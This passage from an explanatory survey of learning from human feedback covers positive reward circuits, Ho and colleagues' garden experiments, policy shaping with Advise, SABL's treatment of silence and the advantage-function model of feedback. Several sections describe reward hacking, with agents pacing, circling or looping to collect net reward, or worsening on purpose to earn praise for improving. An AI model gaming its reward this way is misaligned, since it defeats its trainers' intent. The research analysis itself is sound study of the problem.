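- Starting from ten cells off the shortest route, 18 of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 reached the water from every cell within 100 steps. Agents trained at lower discount factors did so less often.
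- When an obstacle blocked the shortest route two cells before the water, 9 of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 found another way. One of 14 did so at 0.9, one of 12 at $\gamma = 1$, and none at lower values.

The second test resembles the corridor with the locked door. Some of the agents that planned ahead had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. But more than half of them still failed. The groups may also have had different amounts of practice in the cells off the route.

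The remedy only cancels the effect of a reward that is too high everywhere by the same amount. Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives +1 for every step in either direction, to encourage the robot to keep moving. Pacing then earns as much per step as walking to the door again and again, so the robot has no reason to prefer the door in either version of the task.

### Planning only near the agent

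An agent can update the value of every cell in a 30-cell maze 40 times per move, but it can't do the same for every position in a large building. Most reinforcement learning algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. Knox and Stone built an algorithm of this kind, aVI-TAMER, which simulated possible routes of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position and updated only the values along them.

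In the continuing maze at $\gamma = 0.99$, this agent took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, against 93 for VI-TAMER, which updated every cell. Far fewer of these agents than VI-TAMER agents reached the water ten times (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward was again the cause. All values start at 0, and generous feedback quickly raises the values of familiar cells above that. Suppose the corridor robot has only been at $s = 4$ and $s = 3$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From $s = 3$, stepping back leads to a familiar loop worth 2.1. If the robot has never updated the value of $s = 2$, stepping towards the door seems worth 0, so it turns back. A full sweep would have carried value back through the door to the unvisited positions, because the door leads to $s = 4$. Both directions from $s = 3$ would then be worth about 2.1, and a single word of praise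 beyond that point would make heading towards the door worth more.

The agent cannot easily escape by itself, because the trainer can only reward steps near the water if the agent goes there, and the agent will only go there if it expects reward. Starting all predictions at a high value would make it explore, but it would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had already discouraged. Knox and Stone thought this would frustrate and confuse people, and suggested trying a milder starting estimate.

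In 2015, Knox and Stone added results for a continuing version of Mountain Car, using the frozen reward models and another algorithm that favours nearby states. Performance was better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. However, it fell as the discount factor rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. They therefore recommended myopic learning for practical systems and kept planning ahead as a goal for research.

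### Incentives or messages

Generous feedback might be a bad habit that trainers could correct if they understood how the agent learns. It might also follow from what people mean by a reward. A parent who gives a child a sticker for using the toilet could be offering an incentive, hoping the child will want more stickers, or could be telling the child that using the toilet was the right thing to do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) devised a task in which these two intentions call for different feedback.

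A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to walk two tiles up and then two to the right to reach a house. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog must avoid. Suppose the dog goes up, up and right, and then turns down through the garden and back to the start. It makes four good moves, counting the one that takes it out of the garden, and two bad ones. A teacher who marks each move as right or wrong will give this loop a positive total. A teacher who expects the dog to maximise its reward should make sure that the loop's total is not positive.

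In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece, which covered every possible move on the grid. They responded to each move with a mild electric shock, scolding, nothing, praise or a few treats, which the researchers scored from −1 to +1. Rewards for the loop through the garden added up to 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), a fuller account by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, examined whether people realised that such a loop would be worthwhile for the agent. The researchers asked 39 participants whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing, and 35 thought that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. When the researchers used each participant's own answers to judge which loops were worthwhile,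 36 participants still had at least one.

The average of all responses in this experiment was −0.03, almost neutral, so positive circuits do not require a trainer who gives more reward than punishment. When rewards and punishments are equal in size, they cancel out in the corridor, because every step back needs one step forward to undo it. In the garden, they can add up to a net reward, because the dog can return to the start by a route with fewer wrong moves than right ones.

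People also differed in what they rewarded. About two fifths marked moves as right or wrong according to whether they helped the dog reach the house. A similar number rewarded any move onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise by walking back and forth. In the 2015 analysis, only one person's feedback seemed designed for a dog that maximises reward.

#### Trainers who could see the dog learning

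Judging isolated moves by 24 different dogs is an unusual way to teach, and people might stop giving unnecessary rewards once a dog has learned the task. A second experiment therefore had 37 people each train a single dog over eight game days. The dog improved according to a script, whatever the trainer did, and on the last day it walked round the loop. By then people were giving smaller rewards for correct moves, but the rewards for the loop still totalled 0.67 on average, and the total was positive for 24 of the 37 trainers.

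With a longer script, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, the average total fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. This is the study's best evidence for the incentive view, since an incentive designer would also phase out rewards along the way. But people kept rewarding the correct intermediate moves, and nothing in the script had given them a reason to worry about loops.

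The last set of experiments gave them that reason. In three studies, each with 180 people, the dogs or children in the game actually learned from the feedback. Some maximised the sum of future reward, while others treated each response as a clue to the behaviour the teacher wanted. Participants had ten game days of at most ten moves each.

People successfully taught the learners that looked for clues. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but many walked back and forth on it instead of entering the house. Learners that planned with a map of the grid were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding these loops. Their teachers did not cut the rewards for intermediate moves in response, and in the first study they gave the planners slightly more reward than the trial-and-error learners.

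The task could be taught. Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished moves into the garden or back along the path. This simulated teacher successfully taught all six kinds of learner. The human teachers could have done the same, but few of them found this strategy in the time available.

These experiments are strong evidence that people do not naturally design incentives for a reward maximiser. They are weaker evidence for any particular alternative, because neither of the two models Ho and colleagues compared predicted that so many people would reward any move onto the path. The learners were also cartoons on a nine-tile grid. Teachers with more practice, or with a real dog, might adjust their feedback, as some maze trainers seem to have done when they switched to punishment.

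Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. An agent that only added up its losses would ignore the first kind.

### Reward hacking with an accurate reward model

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer or trainer wanted. The pacing robot fits this description because it scores better on its learning objective than a robot that leaves, but worse on the trainer's task.

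The term also covers agents that exploit errors in a learned reward model. The same problem can arise with models fitted to human comparisons, where the agent finds behaviour that the model rates highly but people would not. Showing people this behaviour and adding their ratings to the training data should lower the reward that the model predicts for it.

In the corridor, the agent can pace even when its model predicts the trainer's feedback exactly, so more feedback of the same kind would not correct this. The mistake is to treat the trainer's judgements as quantities to accumulate. To stop the pacing, a designer has to lower the discount factor, make the task continue after the agent reaches the goal, or interpret the signals differently.

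Real experiments can mix the two faults. The Mountain Car agents trained for thousands of episodes on frozen models, so no trainer could respond when a car began to circle. Some of those circuits may have passed through situations that the trainers had hardly ever judged. The maze trainers could respond to a loop as it happened, but Knox and Stone counted positive circuits in the final models, which also had to cover cells the frog seldom visited. The first garden experiment separates the faults most clearly, because people rated every possible move directly. The loop's total reward was still positive when it was calculated from those ratings, without a learned model.

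## Human feedback as evidence about the right action

In the garden experiments, most of people's individual ratings were sensible, but together they let an agent gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions. A TAMER agent avoids such loops by considering only the rating it expects for the next action. Policy shaping avoids them by treating each signal as evidence about which action is right, so the agent can still plan ahead using a reward from another source.

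Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), assume that the trainer knows the best action and labels the agent's latest action "right" or "wrong", but that some of the labels are incorrect. In the corridor, the trainer's +1 becomes "right" and the −0.5 becomes "wrong". The sizes of the numbers no longer matter, so the designer does not have to decide how many points a "right" is worth.

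### From labels to probabilities

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate of $C$, the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received $r$ "right" labels and $w$ "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it is not, the probability is $(1-C)^r C^w$. An agent that starts out thinking both cases equally likely can apply Bayes' rule, and the result depends only on the difference $\Delta = r - w$:

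$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 2$, the probability that the action is optimal is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) \approx 0.94$. Two "right" labels give this result, as do three "right" labels and one "wrong" one. Each additional "right" multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 for this trainer. For a trainer with $C = 0.55$, the factor is 1.22, so about seven labels equal one from the better trainer. At $C = 0.5$, the labels are random and the agent ignores them.

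The formula treats each action separately, so several actions in a state can be optimal. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has only one action in mind in each state. A label on one action then also says something about the others:

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_{s,j}}.$$

Suppose the corridor robot steps away from the door once and the trainer labels this "wrong". With $C = 0.8$, the formula gives $0.8^{-1} = 1.25$ for stepping away and $0.2^{-1} = 5$ for stepping towards the door. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the robot favours the door before the trainer has commented on any step towards it. Negative feedback is less informative when there are more actions. With four actions, one "right" raises an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.57, whereas one "wrong" lowers it to 0.08 and raises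 each of the other three to only 0.31.

### Adding a reward from the task

Advise works alongside a reinforcement learner that receives a programmed reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each action value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a value for every action many times and counts how often each action comes out highest. These frequencies form a policy $\pi_R$, which the agent multiplies by the policy from the labels:

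$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\,\pi_F(s,a).$$

If the corridor robot's experience of reward gives stepping towards the door a probability of 0.3, and the labels give it 0.94, the products are $0.3 \times 0.94 = 0.282$ for stepping towards the door and $0.7 \times 0.06 = 0.042$ for stepping away. The robot therefore steps towards the door with a probability of 0.87. A source with no information gives every action the same probability, so it doesn't change the result.

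The labels never enter the action values, so praise in one state cannot propagate to other states and make a loop appear rewarding. However, the method depends on accurate estimates of the learner's uncertainty. Griffith and colleagues found that these estimates shrank too quickly in Bayesian Q-learning, and they corrected this with an exploration parameter hand-tuned for each game.

Before policy shaping, designers combined the two sources by putting the human signal on the same scale as the reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of doing so in Mountain Car. They gave each of two frozen TAMER models $\hat{H}$, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19, to a Sarsa agent that also received the task's reward of −1 per time step. They ran each combination at least 30 times,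 for 500 episodes a run.

| Method | How the agent uses $\hat{H}$ | Total reward, compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds it to the task reward, with a shrinking weight | Higher |
| Extra feature | Uses it as another input for estimating action values | Lower |
| Starting values | Fits the action values to it before learning begins | No consistent gain |
| Permanent bonus | Adds it to the action values in both choices and updates | Higher |
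| Extra action | Gains the option "do what TAMER would do" | Higher with the best trainer's model, much lower with the typical one |
| Action biasing | Adds it to the action values only when choosing, with a shrinking weight | Highest |
| Control sharing | Lets TAMER choose the action, with a shrinking probability | Second highest |
| Potential-based shaping | Uses the best rating in each state as that state's potential | Little changed |

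These results are for agents whose action values started low, at about −120. When the values started at 0, which was too high, every action the agent tried fell in value, so following the trainer's model made the recommended actions look worse than the untried ones.

The two most successful methods changed what the agent did without changing its value updates, and only these two collected more reward than a TAMER agent using the best trainer's model. Knox and Stone suggested that human feedback mostly compares actions within a state, because potential-based shaping, which uses only information about states, had a weak effect. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about the value of states.

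The corridor example shows why keeping the signal out of the value updates is safer. Suppose the task reward is −1 per step, $\gamma = 1$, and the designer adds the original trainer's feedback multiplied by a fixed weight $k$. A step back and a step forward then earn $-2 + 0.5k$ together, so the robot paces forever if $k$ is greater than 4. With action biasing, the same weight only makes the robot more likely to choose the step towards the door, and its action values still include the −1 reward for every step.

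Action biasing still needs a weight that converts human feedback to the scale of the task's reward, and a schedule for reducing that weight. Knox and Stone tried four to six powers of ten for each such setting and reported the best. Advise uses the trainer's reliability in place of these settings.

### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. Pac-Man had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. Frogger had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent received 500 points for winning, −500 for losing, and −1 for each time step.

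A simulated teacher, rather than a person, gave feedback while the agents learned. Someone had labelled the optimal action in every state beforehand, and the teacher used these labels. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off all but one of them to satisfy their assumption of a single right action. The simulation let them vary the teacher's reliability $C$ and its likelihood $L$ of responding to an action.

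The scores below cover the first 300 episodes. A score of 0 means no gain over the learner without feedback, and 1 means the maximum possible gain. The published table's headings swap the values of $L$ and $C$ for two conditions, so the descriptions here follow the paper's text and learning curves.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
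| On every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| On every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| On 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| On 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
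| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight comparisons. It lost to both action biasing and reward shaping in Pac-Man with moderately good feedback. It also lost narrowly to action biasing in Frogger with 55% correct labels, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Griffith and colleagues explain the Pac-Man result by saying that action biasing gave too much weight to the labels, but that the extra push towards the goal happened to help with this amount of feedback.

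Advise had its clearest advantage when labels were nearly random, which badly hurt the other methods in Pac-Man but barely affected Advise. However, Advise knew the teacher's true reliability, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. In a further test that partly answers this objection, Griffith and colleagues varied the number of points per label for action biasing. They found no single value that suited both a teacher whose labels were 80% correct and one whose labels were 55% correct. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 helped with the first teacher and was very harmful with the second.

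Reward shaping also produced positive circuits, which are loops that earn the agent net reward. In Frogger, the agent could enter an endless loop if a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers had to keep the value at 1, while winning was worth 500. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came near.

On a larger, six-by-six Frogger grid with four cars and 33,360 labelled states, Advise still learned faster than the learner without feedback, but the other three methods made almost no difference. Their settings reduced the influence of feedback on a schedule that suited the small grid, so on the larger grid it faded before the agent had learned enough from reward. Advise instead relies on an estimate of how reliable the labels are, which does not depend on the size of the grid.

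Designers seldom know $C$ exactly. When the true value was 0.8, Advise performed about as well with an estimate of 0.55 as it did without feedback, and it learned faster with an estimate of 1.0 than with the correct value. Griffith and colleagues warned that an overestimate could lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare, but still recommended an estimate slightly above the true value.

### Pac-Man with human teachers

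*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people. The participants first played Pac-Man themselves, then watched recorded games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, which gave them time to judge it. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results had to come from the labels.

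Q-learning agents then played 1,000 games each, using the stored labels with $C$ set at 0.7. Cederborg and colleagues measured the quality of the labels by the average score over these games:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
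| People told that silence would count as criticism | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best, but it knew only one winning policy and labelled other ways of winning as bad, while the participants approved of several good strategies. The human labels helped the agent, but the simulated teacher was a weak standard of comparison. The experiment also avoided two difficulties of live training, because the pauses made credit assignment easy and the participants never saw the agent learn from their labels.

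On average, participants gave no feedback on about 30% of moves. Advise ignores these moves, but Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting silence as "right" or as "wrong". Counting it as "right" improved the results, even for people who had been told that the agent would take silence as criticism.

Counting silence as "right" may have helped simply because most of the recorded moves were worth copying, so this result does not prove that people mean approval when they say nothing. The recorded games came from the experimenters, and their moves were much better than random. The agents did significantly better when Cederborg and colleagues labelled every move "good", without using any human judgement, than when they labelled every move "bad".

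### Learning what a trainer's silence means

An agent that converts a trainer's signals to +1, −1 and 0 has no clear way to handle the 0, which stands for silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that the agent could keep the action because 0 is better than −1, or change it because another action might have earned +1. The right response depends on the trainer's habits. Silence suggests the action was wrong if the trainer praises every good action, but suggests it was right if the trainer speaks up only about mistakes.

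Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this idea into an algorithm called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. In its model of the trainer, feedback on an action comes about in two steps:

1. The trainer judges whether the action matches the policy they have in mind, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$.
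2. If the trainer thinks the action is right, they stay silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise give a reward. If they think it is wrong, they stay silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise give a punishment.

The probability of silence is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ after a right action and $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ after a wrong one. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, three kinds of trainer give these results:

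| Trainer's strategy | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Suppose the corridor robot has no other evidence, steps away from the door, and hears nothing. The probability that stepping away is right drops from 0.5 to 0.14 if the trainer is reward-focused, and rises to 0.86 if the trainer is punishment-focused. If the trainer is balanced, it stays at 0.5. With a balanced trainer, SABL's calculation is the same as in the version of Advise with one right action, with $C = 1 - \varepsilon$, although SABL has no programmed reward to combine it with.

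SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, infers it during training. If the agent already knows the right action in some situations, it can check whether the trainer has tended to stay silent after right or after wrong actions there. I-SABL alternates between estimating the strategy and the policy until the policy stops changing. For each observation it picks the action with the highest value of

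$$\alpha\,(n^+ - n^-) + \beta\,n^0,$$

where $n^+$, $n^-$ and $n^0$ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed the action. The weight $\alpha$ is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight $\beta$ is positive if the trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

#### The rat-chasing studies

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with a simulated dog guarding a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the trainer had to teach the dog to run towards the correct side. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so an algorithm that maximised reward could not get caught in a loop.

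In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL, set for a balanced trainer, learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. A TAMER-like algorithm that averaged the rewards and ignored silences did so in 17%, and a Cobot-like algorithm that counted silence as 0 did so in 19%. SABL's advantage over the TAMER-like algorithm cannot have come from its treatment of silence, because both ignored it. SABL also differed from the other algorithms in using only the last signal after each action, so a trainer could correct a mistake at once, while the others added up all the signals.

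The second study tested the inference about silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Only 26 people finished training a dog, and the researchers had recruited them from dog-training forums, where people commonly reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour. I-SABL's advantage over SABL should be largest with such trainers.

Across both studies, trainers followed a reward-focused strategy in 125 sessions, a balanced one in 93 and a punishment-focused one in 6, and in 3 sessions they rarely responded. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) then repeated the task with paid online workers. Among those who trained a dog, 85% of sessions were balanced and 14% reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. The amount an agent can learn from a trainer's silence therefore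 depends heavily on who the trainer is.

#### Inferring the goal

Loftin and colleagues also tried the algorithms in a task where each move affects the next, a grid of 15 by 15 cells with a simulated trainer. They assumed that the trainer wanted the agent to reach one of 48 goals while avoiding neither, one or both of two kinds of obstacle. This gave 192 possible policies, and the agent updated the probability of each after every move. These are the average numbers of steps before it identified the right one:

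| Algorithm | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | usually failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 | usually failed | 51 |

When the agent assumed the opposite of the trainer's strategy, it did very badly, because it treated silence after its mistakes as approval, or silence after its successes as criticism. I-SABL came close to the best result for the first two trainers and learned somewhat more slowly with the third. The punishment-focused trainer had to give it only about 15 signals.

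An agent of this kind can learn the goal, which TAMER does not. In the corridor, the possible goals might be "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door". One "right" for a step towards the near door would change what the robot does at every position, including those where it has had no feedback. However, the designer has to list the possible goals in advance, and the agent needs a map to work out the best route to each.

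### Where the assumptions fail

#### One right action

If a trainer approves of two actions in the same state, the version of Advise that assumes a single correct action treats the labels as conflicting. Suppose a robot can pass a table on the left, pass it on the right, or turn back, and $C = 0.8$. If the trainer praises passing on the left once, the probability that this action is correct is 0.67. If the trainer later praises passing on the right as well, that probability drops to 0.44, the same as for passing on the right, while turning back gets 0.11. The robot still avoids turning back, but the second piece of praise has made it less confident about passing on the left.

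In the reviews NIPS published with *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer called the assumption too strong. Griffith and colleagues replied that if several actions were labelled as right, they would still become more likely than the others, but more slowly. A designer who expects several good actions can also use the first formula, though the agent then learns less from each label.

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, later did so with a neural network. Another reason for the change was that Advise keeps a separate count for every state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings may never be in exactly the same state twice. Their network estimates the probability $y$ that an action is optimal, and trains on the labels by predicting "right" with probability $yC + (1-y)(1-C)$. Averaged over 100 random settings of a simulated arm-reaching task, it did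 significantly better than a method based on TAMER when all the labels were correct. With 75% or 60% correct labels, the difference was not significant. As in the original experiments, the feedback was simulated and the algorithm knew how reliable it was.

#### Independent errors

Advise treats each repeated label as independent evidence. But a trainer who mistakenly believes a safe move is dangerous will label it "wrong" every time. With $C = 0.8$, one such label reduces the probability that the move is right to 0.2, and five reduce it to about 0.001, although all five come from the same mistaken belief. The agent will then hardly ever try the move, so it has little chance to learn from the task reward that the move is safe. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

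Timing can cause repeated errors too. Griffith and colleagues left credit assignment for later work, so Advise applies each label to the action just performed. In the corridor, a trainer who presses "right" to make the robot turn round labels the step it has just taken away from the door. After two presses, the robot assigns that step a 0.94 probability of being right. The NIPS reviewer who had objected to the single right action also suggested that an algorithm that allows for errors should cope better with late responses. This is plausible when delays vary at random, but a trainer who always presses early or late will mislead it consistently.

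#### A constant error rate

Loftin and colleagues estimated from the explicit feedback that trainers were wrong about 8.5% of the time in the first two rat-chasing studies and 3.4% of the time in one of the studies with paid workers. These error rates correspond to $C$ values of about 0.92 and 0.97, well above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues chose for Pac-Man. But trainers could easily see which side a rat was coming from, and people would presumably make more mistakes in a harder task.

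Reliability can also vary within a task. Suppose a trainer is right 95% of the time in obvious situations and 65% of the time in difficult ones, and the two are equally common. The average is 0.8, so Advise multiplies the odds by 4 for each "right" label. It should multiply them by 19 in the obvious situations and by less than 2 in the difficult ones. The agent will be too confident in the labels it receives in difficult situations.

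The meaning of silence may also change during training. In about 85% of sessions in the first rat-chasing study, trainers kept the same strategy throughout. The most common change was from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one. One participant rewarded every correct response at first and only some of them later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Early in training, this person's silence meant a mistake, but later it might also follow a correct response. I-SABL fits a single strategy to the whole session, so it cannot represent this change.

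#### A trainer who ignores the agent's progress

Advise and SABL assume that the trainer compares each action with a fixed target policy. The same NIPS reviewer questioned this because trainers often teach a new behaviour in stages, as with the dog that had to touch a circle on a wall. Someone teaching a rat to pull a chain first says "right" when it approaches the chain, but later says "wrong" or nothing for the same action, without having made a mistake. Such changes may be common, since MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent has been behaving.

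Counting labels makes an agent slow to follow the change. If the trainer has called an action "right" ten times, it takes ten "wrong" labels to bring Advise's estimate that the action is right back down to 50%. Griffith and colleagues replied that in such cases the feedback guides exploration and the agent then learns the proper behaviour from the task's reward. This works for the rat if there is food at the end of the chain, but not for the dogs in the rat-chasing studies, whose only reward came from their trainers.

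## Human feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

Someone who praises a rat for approaching the chain and later stops has a reason for doing so, but Advise and SABL treat the change as an error. MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback policy-dependent if it changes with how the agent has been behaving, and they ran an experiment to find out whether people give this kind of feedback.

### One step by three dogs

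Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible without entering the green cells. They read that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells. An alright dog went left, then up, then on to the goal, which avoided the green cells but was not the shortest way around them. A good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats, and "do nothing" at 0.

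Each dog walked to the goal three times and followed a script, whatever the trainer did. In the first two walks it was bad, alright or good, depending on the trainer's group. In the last walk every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that walk, which was the same move from the same cell in all three groups:

| First two walks | Last walk | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
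|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had improved and to punish it otherwise. The improving group differed significantly from the steady and worsening groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Trainers varied widely, however. Feedback for the improved dog had a mean of 9.8 and a median of 24, which implies that some people punished it quite heavily.

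A fixed reward function over states and actions cannot produce these averages, because it would have to assign both 9.8 and −18.3 to the same step. Random errors by the trainers would not explain the difference either, because they would have the same average effect in every group.

A designer could account for the numbers by adding the dog's recent record to the description of its state, so that the reward depends on the record, the cell and the action. But an agent that maximised this reward might gain by behaving badly for a while to earn praise for improving, which would be a new kind of positive circuit.

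The experiment may overstate how readily people make such comparisons, since the instructions described the dog's ability and the examples prompted trainers to compare it with other dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues also do not report how many people took part. Still, the result is hard to explain if trainers give each move a fixed score.

### Tapering and fatigue

There were earlier signs of policy-dependent feedback. Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, as Cobot's users did when they fell silent. We would expect this if people reward improvement, because an agent that has learned the task has little left to improve. But trainers might also give less feedback because they get tired.

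MacGlashan and colleagues cite *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), among other studies, as evidence of tapering. *How humans teach agents* recorded how often people gave feedback to TAMER agents playing Tetris. The researchers' main hypothesis was that trainers would cut their feedback sharply once the agent seemed to be doing reasonably well. If so, people who did not know that they were teaching might keep giving feedback for longer and train better agents. One group of 27 knew that the agent was learning from them, while another group of 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording. The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. For both measures, the data made it more than four times as probable that the groups did not differ as that they did.

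This result does not explain why feedback tapers, but a second experiment by Knox and colleagues provides evidence on whether fatigue is the cause. Some agents always made the move they predicted the trainer would rate highest. Others deliberately chose worse moves when the trainer's feedback had recently become less frequent. If trainers give less feedback because they are tired, worse moves should not make them give more.

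Across all trainers, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. But many of the agents never learned to play well, so their deliberately bad moves would hardly have stood out. Among trainers whose agents did learn, those with misbehaving agents gave more feedback, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), with 10 trainers in one group and 16 in the other. This suggests that the amount of feedback depended on more than how tired the trainers were, but it does not show that people compare actions with past behaviour, because a trainer with fixed standards might also give more feedback on bad moves than on good ones.

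Ho and colleagues also suggested that rewards shrank in their garden task because some teachers try to wean the learner off them.

The three-walk experiment distinguishes comparison from fatigue better than any count of feedback can. A tired trainer gives less feedback, which moves the average feedback towards 0 but does not turn a reward into a punishment. Every trainer also judged the critical step at the same stage, after only two short walks.

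### The advantage function as a model of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback is useful as well as common. They take three strategies from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how reinforcement changes behaviour:

- Diminishing returns: the trainer gradually reduces the reward for a good action as the agent adopts it. The trainer then has less to do, and there is no need to declare that training is over.
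- Differential feedback: the trainer gives stronger signals for larger improvements or larger lapses, which shows the agent which changes matter most.
- Rewarding a middling action first and punishing it later: the trainer accepts a partial improvement until the agent has made it, and then asks for more. The agent always has a direction to move in, even if it would be unlikely to find the best behaviour by chance.

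The researchers call the last strategy policy shaping, but it has no connection with the algorithms of that name by Griffith and colleagues.

The advantage function, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, produces all three patterns. MacGlashan and colleagues show this for a state with three possible actions, each of which leads to some other state where the agent already behaves optimally. What the agent does in this one state then has no effect on the action values. Suppose these values are 0, 5 and 10. The state value $V$ depends on which action the agent usually takes:

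| What the agent usually does | State value | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| The middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| The best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action has an advantage of +5 while the agent takes the worst action and −5 once it has learned to take the best one, so the trainer first rewards the middle action and later punishes it. While the agent takes the worst action, the best action gets twice as much reward as the middle one, which is differential feedback. The reward for the best action also fades gradually. If the agent takes the best action with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the worst, the best action's advantage is $10 - 10p$, which falls from 10 to 5 when $p$ reaches 0.5, and to 1 when $p$ reaches 0.9.

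If bad, alright and good behaviour count as 0, 5 and 10, the same table gives predictions for the virtual dogs. An alright step should earn positive feedback after bad behaviour, none after alright behaviour and negative feedback after good behaviour. Trainers did reward the dog that had improved and punish the one that had got worse. But they also punished the dog that had stayed the same, at least as severely as the one that had got worse. Later regret-based models of preference compare a step with the best available one. That would give −5 in all three cases, which wrongly predicts punishment for the dog that had improved. Perhaps people expect a dog in training to get better, and so see a dog that repeats its mistake as ignoring them.

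Human generosity is another poor fit. The advantages in any state average exactly 0 over the actions the agent takes there:

$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) = 0.$$

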